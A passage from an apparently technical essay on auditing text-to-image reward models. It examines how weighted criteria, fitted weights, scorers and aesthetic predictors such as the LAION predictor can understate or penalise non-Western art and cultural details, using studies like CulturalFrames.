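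Resampling would show directly how uncertain the weights are. The developer draws 256 pairs at random from the original 256, so that some occur more than once and others not at all, fits the weights again, and repeats this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each criterion gives a range. The share of fits in which a criterion gets no weight shows how easily another one could replace it. *DSArena* reports ranges of this kind for its coefficients. For AutoRubric-T2I, the scorer's answers already exist and each regression takes less than a second, so a thousand fits would take about a quarter of an hour.

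These ranges would still be too narrow, because Gemini generated the criteria from the same pairs and would have generated different criteria from other pairs. Capturing that uncertainty means repeating the whole search, which takes hours each time. Resampling also can't correct for the selection of pairs, which favored clear winners, or show what raters from other cultures would choose.

### Different weights, nearly the same predictions

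Research on decision-making from the 1970s gives good reason to doubt that a reward's weights are right just because it predicts new choices well. Dawes reports comparisons in which he and Bernard Corrigan replaced fitted weights with equal weights, and with 10,000 sets of weights that were random except for having the right signs. The table gives the correlations between predictions and outcomes. Those for the fitted weights were measured on new cases.

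| Outcome | Random weights, average | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis, from 11 test scores | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of graduate students, from 10 measures | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students, from 3 measures | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Fitting the weights clearly helped with the diagnoses. For the students, equal weights did better than fitted ones, and random weights were not far behind. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum", a term from von Winterfeldt and Edwards, meaning that weights can differ a lot from the best ones with little loss of accuracy.

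A small calculation shows why. Take two standardised variables X and Y with correlation r. The sums 2X + Y and X + 2Y have opposite priorities, yet their correlation is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

which is 0.80 if X and Y are unrelated, 0.93 if r is 0.5, and 0.99 if r is 0.9. The more two criteria overlap, the less it matters for prediction how the weight divides between them. Wainer concludes that someone interested only in prediction will rarely need unequal weights. The result requires the signs to be right and the variables to be on a common scale, so it doesn't apply directly to AutoRubric-T2I's raw scores.

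The evidence from image rewards still looks similar. In the ablation above, replacing equal weights with positive fitted ones adds 1.0 point on MMRB2 for HPDv3 and 1.8 for Pick-a-Pic. The later steps, which search for better criteria and choose more varied pairs, add another 2.4 and 4.2 points respectively. VisionReward lost less than four points of accuracy when its weights came from only 200 pairs, even though having fewer than four pairs per question must have left the individual weights extremely uncertain.

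Xu and colleagues also masked VisionReward's smallest weights, setting them to zero after the full fit, and accuracy stayed high. Masking is a sensible way to shorten the list of questions, but it doesn't prove that the masked questions are irrelevant to people, because other questions may carry the same information. If a question's answers differ between the two images in only 1% of pairs, masking it can't change accuracy by more than one percentage point, even if it determines the result for every pair that contains an ink painting. Xu and colleagues report only overall accuracy for this test, not accuracy by style.

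The flat maximum makes a style gap harder to diagnose but easier to reduce. If many sets of weights predict almost equally well, a developer can look for one with a smaller gap and lose little accuracy. An auditor could also collect sets of weights whose accuracy is within, say, one percentage point of the best and report the smallest and largest style gap among them. A gap that appears in all of them doesn't depend on which set the fit happened to select. If the gap ranges from 0 to −1.4, as it does for the woodblock print, the published weights don't establish whether the raters' choices imply any gap. This comparison requires images from the tradition in question, and every set would still share the same criteria and scorer.

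### Causes that are not on the list

A weight can also stand in for something that has no criterion. Suppose raters give realistic lighting a true weight of 0.3 and attractive faces a true weight of 1.0, but the list doesn't mention faces. Suppose too that lighting and attractiveness go together in the training images, so that an image with a lighting score higher by 1 has an attractiveness score higher by 0.6 on average. The fitted weight for lighting is then approximately

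0.3 + 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.9

The formula is exact for ordinary linear regression and a fair approximation here. Suppose the reward model compares two landscapes without people, an ink painting and a rendering whose lighting score is 0.5 higher. A preference for attractive faces increases the painting's deficit from 0.15 to 0.45 and lowers its chance of winning from 46% to 39%, even though neither picture contains a face.

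Unlisted causes are common in at least one set of judgements about text. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people say they value in AI answers with what they reward. Within conversations, the identity of the model and the position of its answer explained 19.5% of the variance in ratings. Adding seven text measures raised this to 22.6%. When the researchers instead added features that the survey had not asked about, the figure rose slightly more, to 23.1%. Adding both groups raised it to 25.6%.

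The weights also changed with the subject. In conversations about controversial topics, length counted for more and relevance to the prompt counted for less. Likewise, a single weight for realistic lighting may be an average of a high weight for portraits and a low one for prints.

The simplest remedy for a suspected cause is to measure it and include it in the fit. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) does this with length, estimating how much each feature of an answer changes its chance of winning at a fixed length. *DSArena* fits each feature separately and then all nine together. A weight that shrinks a lot in the joint fit probably reflected one of the other features. In the example above, the developer would add a score for attractiveness and see whether the weight for lighting falls from 0.9 towards 0.3.

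Refitting the weights without one criterion shows whether the other criteria can replace it. *CDRRM* (2026) measures redundancy in a reward model for text by removing one to three criteria at random from the training data and retraining the model. For a weighted sum of image criteria, the developer would remove realistic lighting, refit the other weights and compare the results with the original fit. If accuracy falls and the other weights barely change, lighting carried information that no other criterion did. If accuracy holds and the weight for sharp detail rises from 1 to 2, lighting and sharp detail were interchangeable on these image pairs.

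However, a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the information was about lighting. Deleting the criterion in the example would also remove the only trace of attractive faces from the reward, and that alone would lower accuracy. Adding suspected causes works only for those that somebody has thought of and a scorer can measure. Separating lighting from attractiveness requires pairs of images in which one differs and the other doesn't, and ordinary preference data may contain very few.

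## Bias in missing criteria and in the scorer

Two kinds of bias would not show up in the weights, even if the weights were exact and fitted to unlimited data. People may choose images for reasons that never become criteria, and the scorer may misjudge images from one tradition on a criterion that sounds neutral. The prompt templates in Kao and colleagues' appendix show how AutoRubric-T2I can drop such a reason before the weights are fitted.

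### Headings that limit the explanations

Every criterion in AutoRubric-T2I starts as Gemini's explanation of why a person preferred one image. In the first round, the template allows only two grounds for a preference and lists five headings under each.

| Ground | Headings |
|---|---|
| Visual quality | No biological, physical or logical errors; clarity; rich detail; aesthetics and creativity; safety |
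| Match to the prompt | Main subjects; requested style; background and setting; requested attributes; overall meaning |

None of the headings mentions culture, custom or tradition. A rater might prefer one picture of a Korean ancestral rite because the dishes are in the proper rows. Gemini could put this reason under background and setting if it detected the arrangement. But if the preferred picture is also slightly sharper, Gemini could attribute the choice to clarity, and a preference based on knowledge of the rite would count as evidence for a criterion about sharpness.

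The headings can also make an artistic convention count as a fault. For example, Gemini might class the stacked figures of a Persian miniature as a physical error. The safety heading treats political content as a defect, which would penalize a protest mural, although none of the published criteria concerns safety.

A second template extracts rules from the explanation and asks for ones that can be judged "objectively and deterministically". The number of apples in a bowl is easier to judge this way than the liveliness of a calligrapher's brushwork. When Gemini then merges similar rules, it could replace the rule that a hanbok needs a short jacket and a full skirt with a general rule that clothing should match the prompt. The reward would then depend on whether the scorer knows what a hanbok looks like.

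The template for misranked pairs in later rounds omits the ten headings, so a cultural criterion could enter at this stage. However, both HPDv3 tables come from round 3, by which time Gemini had received at most 48 misranked pairs.

A new criterion must also matter in enough pairs to overcome the L1 penalty. Raising its weight from zero lowers the loss at the rate

Σ Δsᵢ × (1 − Pᵢ)

where Δsᵢ is the criterion's score difference in pair i and Pᵢ is the chance that the other criteria already give to the recorded choice. The penalty rises at a rate of 1. Suppose the other criteria leave each relevant pair at 50%, and the new criterion has a difference of 0.9 in those pairs and zero elsewhere. Two relevant pairs give 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.90, so the weight stays at zero. Three give 1.35, and the weight becomes positive. If 1% of all pairs turned on a certain cultural detail, a random sample of 256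 would contain three or more of them only 47% of the time.

Some preferences stay hidden however many pairs are collected, because the two images never differ in the relevant way. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave six image-generation systems 960 prompts that left social values open, such as a teacher and students talking in a classroom. Vision-language models judged the images, and on a sample of 60 they agreed with human reviewers 84% of the time. The images consistently favoured equality over hierarchy and individual autonomy over duty to a group. Setting the scene in China mostly changed the strength of these leanings and seldom reversed them. If both images in nearly every classroom pair show an informal class, the choices can't reveal that some raters would have preferred a formal one.

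### Details that the prompt only implies

AutoRubric-T2I applies one list of criteria to every prompt, so some criteria won't apply to a given image. One table, for example, gives a weight of 1.70 to refraction and internal patterns in glass sculptures, which are irrelevant to a portrait. The scoring template therefore requires a "yes" whenever a criterion mentions specific elements that the prompt does not.

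Cultural details are often left unsaid, however. Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *CulturalFrames*, give the example of a prompt for a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding. Viewers who know such weddings expect a sacred fire and a priest, but the prompt names neither. Suppose the list contained a criterion that Hindu weddings should include a sacred fire, with a weight of 1, and that only image A shows the fire. (The weight and scores are invented.)

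| The scorer treats the fire as | Score of A | Score of B | Chance that a person chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the prompt | 0.95 | 0.10 | 70% |
| Absent from the prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% |

In the second case the criterion has no effect, whatever its weight. It would probably never get a weight, because the scorer follows the same instruction during fitting. The score differences would be near zero in every pair where the fire was only implied, and the L1 penalty would remove the criterion from the list. A reader of the finished table could not tell whether people didn't care about the fire or the template had hidden their preference.

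Kao and colleagues did not test how their scorers treat implied details, so it is unclear how often this happens. Extending the template to elements that the prompt states or implies would be easy to try, but the scorer would then have to identify what a Hindu wedding implies.

### What people expected in CulturalFrames

Nayak and colleagues measured how often generated images miss such expectations. They had GPT-4o turn statements from the Cultural Atlas, an educational reference on customs, into short prompts about family, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates. At least two of three people familiar with the culture had to approve each prompt. This left 983 prompts covering ten countries: Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa.

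Four generators, Flux.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Imagen 3 and GPT-Image, made 3,637 images. That is fewer than four images per prompt, mainly because Imagen 3 refused 290 prompts, mostly under a policy against depicting children.

Three raters judged each image. They had to be nationals of the country who were born there, had spent most of their childhood there and still lived there, though Nayak and colleagues relaxed the residence requirement for China. They scored how well the image matched the prompt as 0, 0.5 or 1. For any score below 1, they recorded whether the image had failed an explicit expectation (stated in the prompt), an implicit one (supplied by the cultural context), or both. They also flagged stereotypes and rated image quality and the image overall.

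The match was unsatisfactory in 44% of ratings. Raters named only explicit failures in 50.3% of these, only implicit ones in 31.2% and both in 17.9%. In total, explicit failures occurred in 68% of the unsatisfactory ratings (about 30% of all ratings) and implicit ones in 49% (about 22% of all ratings). Typical faults were visitors wearing shoes in a Hindu temple and filled buns in place of dumplings at Chinese New Year. When the researchers generated four new images for each of 20 faulty prompts, at least three of the four repeated the fault for every prompt.

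In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two thirds of raters' comments concerned explicit mismatches with the prompt's words. In Japan and Iran, only about a third did, and most concerned implicit mismatches, such as missing rituals or the wrong dress. A reward that checks only what the prompt states would therefore miss more of what matters to the Japanese and Iranian raters than to the Canadian ones.

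The raters often disagreed. Their agreement on how well an image matched the prompt reached 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement is probably real variety within a country, since each country had at least 25 raters.

Overall ratings correlated more strongly with how well the image matched the prompt (rank correlation 0.68) than with image quality (0.45). Nayak and colleagues contrast this with side-by-side comparisons such as Pick-a-Pic, where image quality often dominates. The rating form asked about the prompt first, which may explain part of the difference. People may also care more about the match when the prompt describes their own customs, and weights fitted to choices about fantasy art may understate how much they care about it.

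One remedy is to write the implied details into the prompt. Nayak and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand the 20 lowest-scoring prompts for each country, and the average score of Flux's images rose from 7.3 to 8.4. VIEScore, an automatic measure, produced the scores, and people didn't confirm the gain. Expansion should also help AutoRubric-T2I, because the scorer is less likely to ignore a criterion about a sacred fire when the prompt mentions one.

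### One weight, two scorers

As the example of the Persian miniature's depth showed, a gap can come from the scorer alone. The same can happen with a published weight. Take a prompt for a mountain village at dusk and the criterion with the largest weight in the table for the small scorer and HPDv3, realistic and sophisticated lighting "as specified" (1.5219). Image A is photographic. Image B is an equally faithful ink painting that conveys dusk through darkening washes. Suppose the scorer gives A 0.9 and B 0.5. The lighting criterion then contributes

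1.5219 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.61

to the difference in reward. If the images tie on everything else, the chance that a person chooses the photographic one is 65%.

If a scorer identified the washes as dusk and gave the painting 0.85, the difference would shrink to 0.08 and the chance to 52%, even though the published weight would be the same.

Fitting corrects such an error only if the training pairs include enough ink paintings that people preferred. The low lighting scores would then predict those choices badly, and the weight on lighting would fall. But it would fall for photographs too, where the lighting scores may have been accurate. A single weight can't work well for both kinds of image when the scorer's errors differ between them.

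### Automatic scores beside cultural ratings

CulturalFrames also tests whether automatic measures detect what the raters noticed. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two sets of scores put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. UnifiedReward is the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, further trained on human preferences and ratings. VIEScore prompts GPT-4o for a score and a written reason.

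| Compared with the raters | Match to the prompt | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| VIEScore | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B without that training | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The two best measures come fairly close to the level of agreement between people, which is low. The others, including CLIPScore, HPSv2, VQAScore and TIFA, were clearly worse at judging how well an image matches its prompt. TIFA generates questions about what the prompt explicitly states. VQAScore's result matters for VisionReward because VQAScore answers the question with VisionReward's largest weight.

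Every measure did poorly on image quality. VIEScore was best, just ahead of UnifiedReward at 0.17, while DeQA, a model trained specifically to judge image quality, had a correlation of about zero. HPSv2 did relatively well on quality but poorly on the overall rating, which Nayak and colleagues attribute to the narrow range of raters and prompts in its training data.

The last row of the table raises a concern about AutoRubric-T2I, which also uses a Qwen model that has had no preference training. Its scorers are a generation newer and judge one criterion at a time, so they may well do better. Still, preference training nearly doubled the correlation with cultural ratings, even though the training data did not target culture. Leaving the scorer unmodified protects its visual understanding but gives up whatever produced this gain.

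VIEScore gives written reasons for its scores, and Nayak and colleagues compared these with people's. For images in which at least two raters had explained a fault, they had four language models rate, from 1 to 5, how well VIEScore's reason matched the raters' explanations. The average was 2.19. Giving GPT-4o the instructions written for the human raters raised the average to 2.37 and the correlation with ratings of how well images matched the prompt from 0.30 to 0.32. Even the best-performing measure often gave reasons that differed from people's. AutoRubric-T2I builds its criteria from similar reasons, though its model is newer and is told which image won.

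### Vision-language models as judges of images

The most direct evidence on AutoRubric-T2I's scorers comes from *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026), which tested two models from the same Qwen3-VL family on 300 CulturalFrames prompts. The larger of the two, with 8 billion parameters, is AutoRubric-T2I's small scorer. Each model picked one of three or four images for each prompt, and Seo looked up how well the raters thought that image matched the prompt.

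| Who picks the image | Average rating of the picked image |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.730 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.770 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.799 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.827 |
| Always the highest-rated image | 0.929 |

The 8B model achieved about half of the possible improvement over random choice. The 4B model picked the first image shown 49% of the time, compared with 28% expected by chance. This preference nearly vanished in the 8B model, and it can't affect AutoRubric-T2I, which scores each image separately. But the 8B model's choice still changed with image order on 43% of prompts.

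A better match to the prompt did not guarantee fewer stereotypes. The 4B model's picks had a stereotype rate of 14.8%, compared with 12.5% for random choice, though the difference is uncertain after accounting for the three kinds of error that Seo tested. Most of the difference came from the model's preference for images by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the generator with the highest stereotype ratings. The 8B model showed no clear increase. The 4B model's gain over random choice ranged from 0.107 for Canada to −0.018 for India, but with 30 prompts per country, these differences could be due to chance.

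In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a more complicated pattern in such models than the lean towards Western judgements one might expect. They generated 626 images in matched pairs, with an American and a Chinese version of the same subject, such as a celebratory meal. Five American and five Chinese raters answered evaluative questions about the images on a scale from 1 to 5, as did six models, three from American developers and three from Chinese ones. The table shows the models' average distance from each group of raters.

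| Images | Distance from American raters | Distance from Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

On Chinese images, the models, including the American ones, came much closer to the Chinese raters. The developer's country made a difference of only about 0.1 points.

Part of the explanation is that the models rarely gave low ratings; only 6% to 16% of their answers were a 1 or a 2. Lee and colleagues had deliberately included many items that divided the two groups, and the Chinese raters usually gave these items higher ratings. A model that avoids low ratings will therefore appear closer to the Chinese raters on this set, but might appear closer to the American raters on another. Yet when told to answer as an American would, five of the six models still stayed closer to the Chinese raters on Chinese images. Showing the models examples with ratings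 from either group slightly strengthened the lean toward the Chinese raters.

If AutoRubric-T2I's scorer answers "no" as rarely as these models give a 1, correct and incorrect images will get nearly the same score on some criteria, and those criteria will have little influence.

For art, the evidence is less direct. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares critiques that 15 models wrote about Chinese and Western works. Thirteen of them wrote better critiques of Western art, and the average gap was 0.39 points. The gap was relatively larger among landscapes, so a difference in genre doesn't explain it. *HanMoVLM* (2026) attributes such weaknesses to training data that is mostly Western, but doesn't measure this. A model that writes poorly about ink painting may also score it poorly, though writing a critique and answering a yes/no question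 are different tasks.

Models may also be less reliable on style than on objects. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025), more than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.50 on whether the requested objects were present, but at 0.38 on aesthetics and 0.34 on style. The researchers' ratings of separate qualities also tended to rise and fall together much more than GPT-4o's did. This suggests that criteria scored by a model may separate qualities that people experience as one.

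GPT-4o is an old model by now, and *ImagenWorld* (2026) reports more favourable results. The vision-language model it tested tracked people's ratings of prompt relevance and aesthetic quality well, but was too lenient on defects such as unreadable text. Good average agreement on aesthetics suggests that the scores are reliable for typical images, but a tradition that makes up a tiny part of the benchmark could still be scored low.

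Guo and colleagues found a large bias in HPSv3 when they tested it with real photographs. They took deliberately blurred or grainy pictures from AVA, a collection drawn from photography websites, and wrote prompts that asked for these effects. HPSv3 scored the photographs much lower than clean generated images without the requested effects. Some of the gap may reflect a bias toward the look of generated images, because the two sets of images differed in origin as well as style.

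Bias can also depend on whose taste the model is supposed to represent. *AesBiasBench* (2025) defines aesthetic bias as a judgement of the same image that varies with a person's stated gender, age or education. AutoRubric-T2I's scorer receives no information about the viewer, so this bias could arise only when the prompt mentions an identity.

A scorer that hardly responds to differences between artworks will show little bias between them, so finding no gap does not always mean the scorer is fair. Singh, Bhatia and Joshi (2026), in *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts*, measured how strongly CLIP associated 743 works from the Metropolitan Museum of Art with being masterpieces, high quality or influential. CLIP gave works by women and men nearly the same scores. But the artist's gender, the medium, the century and the picture's proportions together explained less than 2%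 of the variation, and the researchers conclude that the scores were too crude to prove CLIP fair.

### A reward model trained on cultural ratings

If general-purpose scorers miss implied customs, a developer can train a scorer to check for them. Chang and Chen do this with the CulturalFrames ratings in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (July 2026).

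They start from Phi-3.5-vision, a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters, and put the same instruction before every prompt. The instruction directs the model to consider family life, greetings, dining etiquette, religious practice and festive settings, and to penalise stereotypes, but it includes no criteria specific to a country.

They also change how the model computes its score. A vision-language model processes an image in many layers, and small details such as a ritual object can fade from one layer to the next. Chang and Chen compare the model's final internal summary of the prompt and image with the image features that enter the language model's first layer. They average these features, giving more weight to those more relevant to the summary, and convert the average into a single reward. Training uses the usual Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of images for the same prompt.

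Of the 3,323 pairs in the data, about 70% were used for training and 15%, or roughly 500 pairs, for the final test. The table shows how often each evaluator gave the higher score to the image that people rated higher.

| Evaluator | Correct pairs |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 52.6% |
| PickScore | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% |
| VQAScore | 76.8% |
| Chang and Chen's model | 83.5% |

CLIPScore's result seems to conflict with Seo's, where CLIP similarity clearly beat random choice. The results probably differ because these pairs emphasise implicit expectations, while CLIP's advantage in Seo's test came with a large reduction in missing explicit details.

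Removing the cultural instruction, a short reminder about customs, lowered the model's accuracy by nine points to 74.7%, while removing the link to the early image features lowered it only to 81.1%. Chang and Chen removed the instruction only after training, so some of the loss may come from giving the model an input it hadn't been trained on. A version trained without the instruction would have been a better comparison.

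As Chang and Chen acknowledge, the lead over the other evaluators also exists partly because none of the others had been adapted to these data. The model may also have learned to recognise which generator made each image. GPT-Image's average rating for the match to the prompt was 0.85 and Flux's was 0.63, so a model could rank many pairs correctly this way without having learned any customs. A test on images from a generator left out of the training data would show whether it did, but Chang and Chen don't report one.

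About 9% of the original pairs were dropped because the two images had similar ratings. If the model did no better than chance on those pairs, its accuracy over all pairs would still be about 80%, so dropping them changes the reported accuracy only slightly. It could have a greater effect on what the model learns, because some close ratings arise when people from the same country disagree about what is proper.

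Treating each country as a single culture has a similar effect. Three raters from India judged each Indian image, and their average represents a population with many languages, religions and wedding customs. A reward model trained on such averages could learn the customs of the largest groups, or those most active online, and penalise accurate images of smaller groups.

The model returns one number without reasons, so it lacks the readability of weighted criteria. A developer could add its output to AutoRubric-T2I's list as another criterion and fit a weight for it. The table would then show how much cultural plausibility counts in the reward, but not which customs the model had learned.

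## Auditing a reward by scoring and optimising images

An auditor can test a reward without reading its weights by scoring images and comparing the results. This works for single-score models such as HPSv3 and also for weighted criteria, where the results reflect the scorer's errors as well as the weights. The meaning of a score difference depends on the images. Researchers have scored existing art collections, images made to break with conventional taste, and matched images of people. They have also optimised images for a reward to see how the images change.

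### A predictor whose weights have no names

Taylor and colleagues audited the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which rates images from 1 to 10. LAION, the non-profit organisation that released it in 2022, used it to select the images on which Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion. Researchers also use it to compare generators.

This predictor also has weights. IQA-PyTorch's *pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, a page of software documentation, describes a regression that computes the score from CLIP's representation of the image, a list of 768 numbers. Because the regression has only linear layers, each number in effect gets one weight. Anyone could print these weights, but the numbers they multiply have no names, so the only way to learn how the predictor treats Persian miniatures is to score some with it.

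Taylor and colleagues gave it 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. They counted how many scored at least 6 and how many scored at least 6.5, a threshold researchers often use to pick "high-quality" training images. The table shows the results for nine of the museum's 19 departments.

| Department | Images | Median score | Share scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 21.1% |
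| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 8.2% |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 0.7% |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 4.1% |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 0.03% |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0% |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0.02% |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0.1% |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0.02% |

Only 177 images scored 6.5 or higher, and none came from the last four departments. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor's scores reflect white, western tastes in art, with Japanese prints as the main exception.

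### Medium or culture?

The departments differ in medium as well as culture, and medium seems to explain most of the differences between the medians. European Paintings and European Sculpture and Decorative Arts cover the same continent, yet their medians are 1.01 points apart. European Sculpture and Decorative Arts and the department for Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania both consist largely of three-dimensional objects, and their medians differ by 0.01. The median for European Paintings is 1.17 points higher than that for Islamic Art, but the median for European Sculpture and Decorative Arts is only 0.16 higher. Greek and Roman art has the lowest median, although a predictor with a simple bias towards the western canon should score it highly.

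Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for flat, figurative pictures may partly explain the result. Scores for the museum's objects are also harder to interpret, because a vase's score is for a photograph of the vase, often against a plain background.

Medium probably doesn't explain everything. The Islamic department includes flat book paintings as well as ceramics and metalwork, but its median was no higher than that of European decorative arts. Asian Art had 60 images at 6.5 or above, more than the 35 from European Paintings, but the top 177 also contain exactly 60 Japanese woodblock prints. Hokusai made 32 of the museum's top-scoring images and Hiroshige, another Japanese printmaker, made 23. Apparently no Chinese, Korean or Indian painting reached 6.5, though many of these are also flat pictures of landscapes or people.

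The same data would allow a better test. The museum records the medium and culture of its works, so an auditor could compare, for example, Persian and European watercolours from the same century. Taylor and colleagues report mediums only for the 177 highest-scoring images, which isn't enough to separate the two causes.

### Realism in western painting

Images on WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of visual art, vary less in medium. Taylor and colleagues scored 81,444 of them, mostly works by western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Genre describes what a picture shows, and style describes how the artist made it.

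| Genre or style | Images | Median score | Images scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscape | 4,602 | 5.97 | 539 |
| Portrait | 14,112 | 5.90 | 693 |
| Landscape | 13,358 | 5.87 | 505 |
| Abstract painting | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0 |
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 646 |
| Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 634 |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 12 |
| Abstract Expressionism | 2,782 | 4.96 | 0 |

No abstract painting scored as high as 6, and only one of 762 works by Picasso reached 6.5. Édouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard are much less famous French painters of cityscapes, but 376 of their 384 pictures scored at least 6.5.

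Those two painters also distort the figures for their genre. If all their pictures carry the cityscape label, they supply 70% of the cityscapes that score above 6.5. Without them, the share of cityscapes above that threshold drops from 11.7% to 3.9%, almost the same as for landscapes. A genre's result can therefore depend heavily on which artists a collection includes.

The WikiArt scores show a strong preference for realistic, representational pictures within western art. They don't measure a style gap, because that requires images that serve the same prompt, and an abstract painting and a street scene rarely would. They also don't prove that the predictor misjudges popular taste, since most of the groups that Darda and Cross tested also rated abstract paintings below representational ones. But a filter can exclude a whole category of pictures over a moderate difference in score. The median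 scores for landscapes and abstract paintings differ by less than one point, yet a dataset cut off at 6 would contain thousands of the landscapes and none of the abstract paintings.

### What the captions add

LAION's own dataset shows what such filtering did to images from the web. It contains about 1.2 billion images with English captions that scored at least 4.5, of which roughly 625,000 scored at least 6.5. For words that refer to groups of people, Taylor and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information,

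PMI = log(share of captions with the word in the 6.5+ subset / share of captions with the word in the whole dataset)

A positive value means that images captioned with the word were more likely than average to reach 6.5. Captions that mention women, Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were over-represented among the images that did, and captions that mention men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were under-represented.

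Search terms with the same PMI can appear in very different numbers of captions. The terms for "white" and "Latino" both had a PMI of −0.95. With natural logarithms, this means that images with captions matching either term were 39% as likely as the average image to reach 6.5. But the subset contains 9,617 captions with "white" and 26 with the Latino term. The word "white" also occurs in captions about dresses and snow, so it is a poor measure of how the predictor treats White people.

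The predictor scores images without their captions, so any link between caption words and scores must come from the images themselves. The source of the images may matter more than whom they show. Twenty-five websites supply 52% of the 6.5+ subset, and many of them are places where independent artists and photographers share or sell their work. If these artists and photographers depict women more often and also produce polished pictures, captions that mention women will be over-represented even if the predictor responds only to polish.

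The caption results also differ in direction from the museum scores. Captions that mention Asian or African communities were more likely to be included than those that mention European ones. Taylor and colleagues suggest that caption writers may not mention that a person is White because they treat it as the default. Neither the caption results nor the museum scores alone justify a general statement about how the predictor treats Africa.

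### The raters behind the predictor

To find out where these preferences might come from, Taylor and colleagues reconstructed the predictor's history from code, documentation and an unlisted YouTube video they found through LAION's Discord server. Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, built the predictor alone from three sets of rated images.

| Training set | Images | Average ratings per image | Raters |
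|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 210 | Members of DPChallenge, an English-language photography contest site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.5 | 18 LAION volunteers |

In the second set, the 50 most active people gave 87.4% of the ratings. Its documentation warns that the raters were mostly from the United States and Europe and that their taste would lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". Schuhmann chose the form of the regression by looking at results and used his "subjective taste" to decide how much to use each dataset.

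The ratings also mean different things. DPChallenge's members judged photographs against a contest's theme, while the other raters judged images without one. Photographs for themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. Training on the average ratings mixes these scales and discards raters' disagreement, which was greatest for unconventional photographs.

About 60% of the training images are photographs, which may help explain the preference for realism. The regression is small and its training sets are public, so someone could retrain it without the photographs, or with ratings from people in other countries, and score the museum's images again. CLIP's features may also represent oil paintings in more detail than Islamic paintings, in which case new ratings wouldn't remove the whole gap.

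### Images that are meant to be unattractive

The LAION predictor ignores prompts, so it can't follow a request for an unusual style. *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *Position* paper, reports the test described earlier, in which reward models that do read the prompt scored images against prompts rewritten to ask for faults. Each prompt was a caption from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, rewritten to ask for the bad version of two to four qualities, drawn at random from a list that included lighting, colour, clarity, emotion and richness of content.

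Ten generators, including several versions of FLUX and Stable Diffusion, made the ordinary and the unattractive images. A language model judged which image fitted the prompt better. Eighteen people checked a sample of 40 images, and the model agreed with them on 92% of the cases that weren't ties. The table adds the remaining reward models and a second measure, AUROC.

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly | AUROC |
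|---|---|---|
| BLIP, no preference training | 96.5% | 0.888 |
| CLIP, no preference training | 91.3% | 0.810 |
| PickScore | 85.1% | 0.713 |
| HPS, first version | 83.5% | 0.650 |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 0.709 |
| MPS | 70.6% | 0.580 |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 0.385 |

The percentages need care, because the unattractive image was nearly always the right answer. This follows from another figure that Guo and colleagues report, the F1 score. If c is the share of pairs in which a model correctly picks the unattractive image, and e is its share of errors, then

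F1 = 2c / (2c + e)

CLIP has an F1 of 0.954 and an error rate of 0.087, which gives c ≈ 0.90. So the unattractive image was the better fit in about 90% of pairs or more, and a program that always chose it would beat PickScore without reading a word of the prompt. (BLIP's accuracy and F1 don't fit this calculation, so one of them is probably a misprint.)

AUROC avoids the problem. It is the probability that a model favours the unattractive image more strongly in a pair where that image is correct than in a pair where it isn't. A score of 0.5 means the model can't distinguish the two kinds of pair. BLIP and CLIP score well above 0.5, so they respond to the request, while HPSv2.1 hardly distinguishes the two kinds. The scores depend on the few pairs in which the ordinary image fitted better, so small differences between models mean little. HPSv3's result doesn't depend on small differences,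 because it ranked most pairs the wrong way round.

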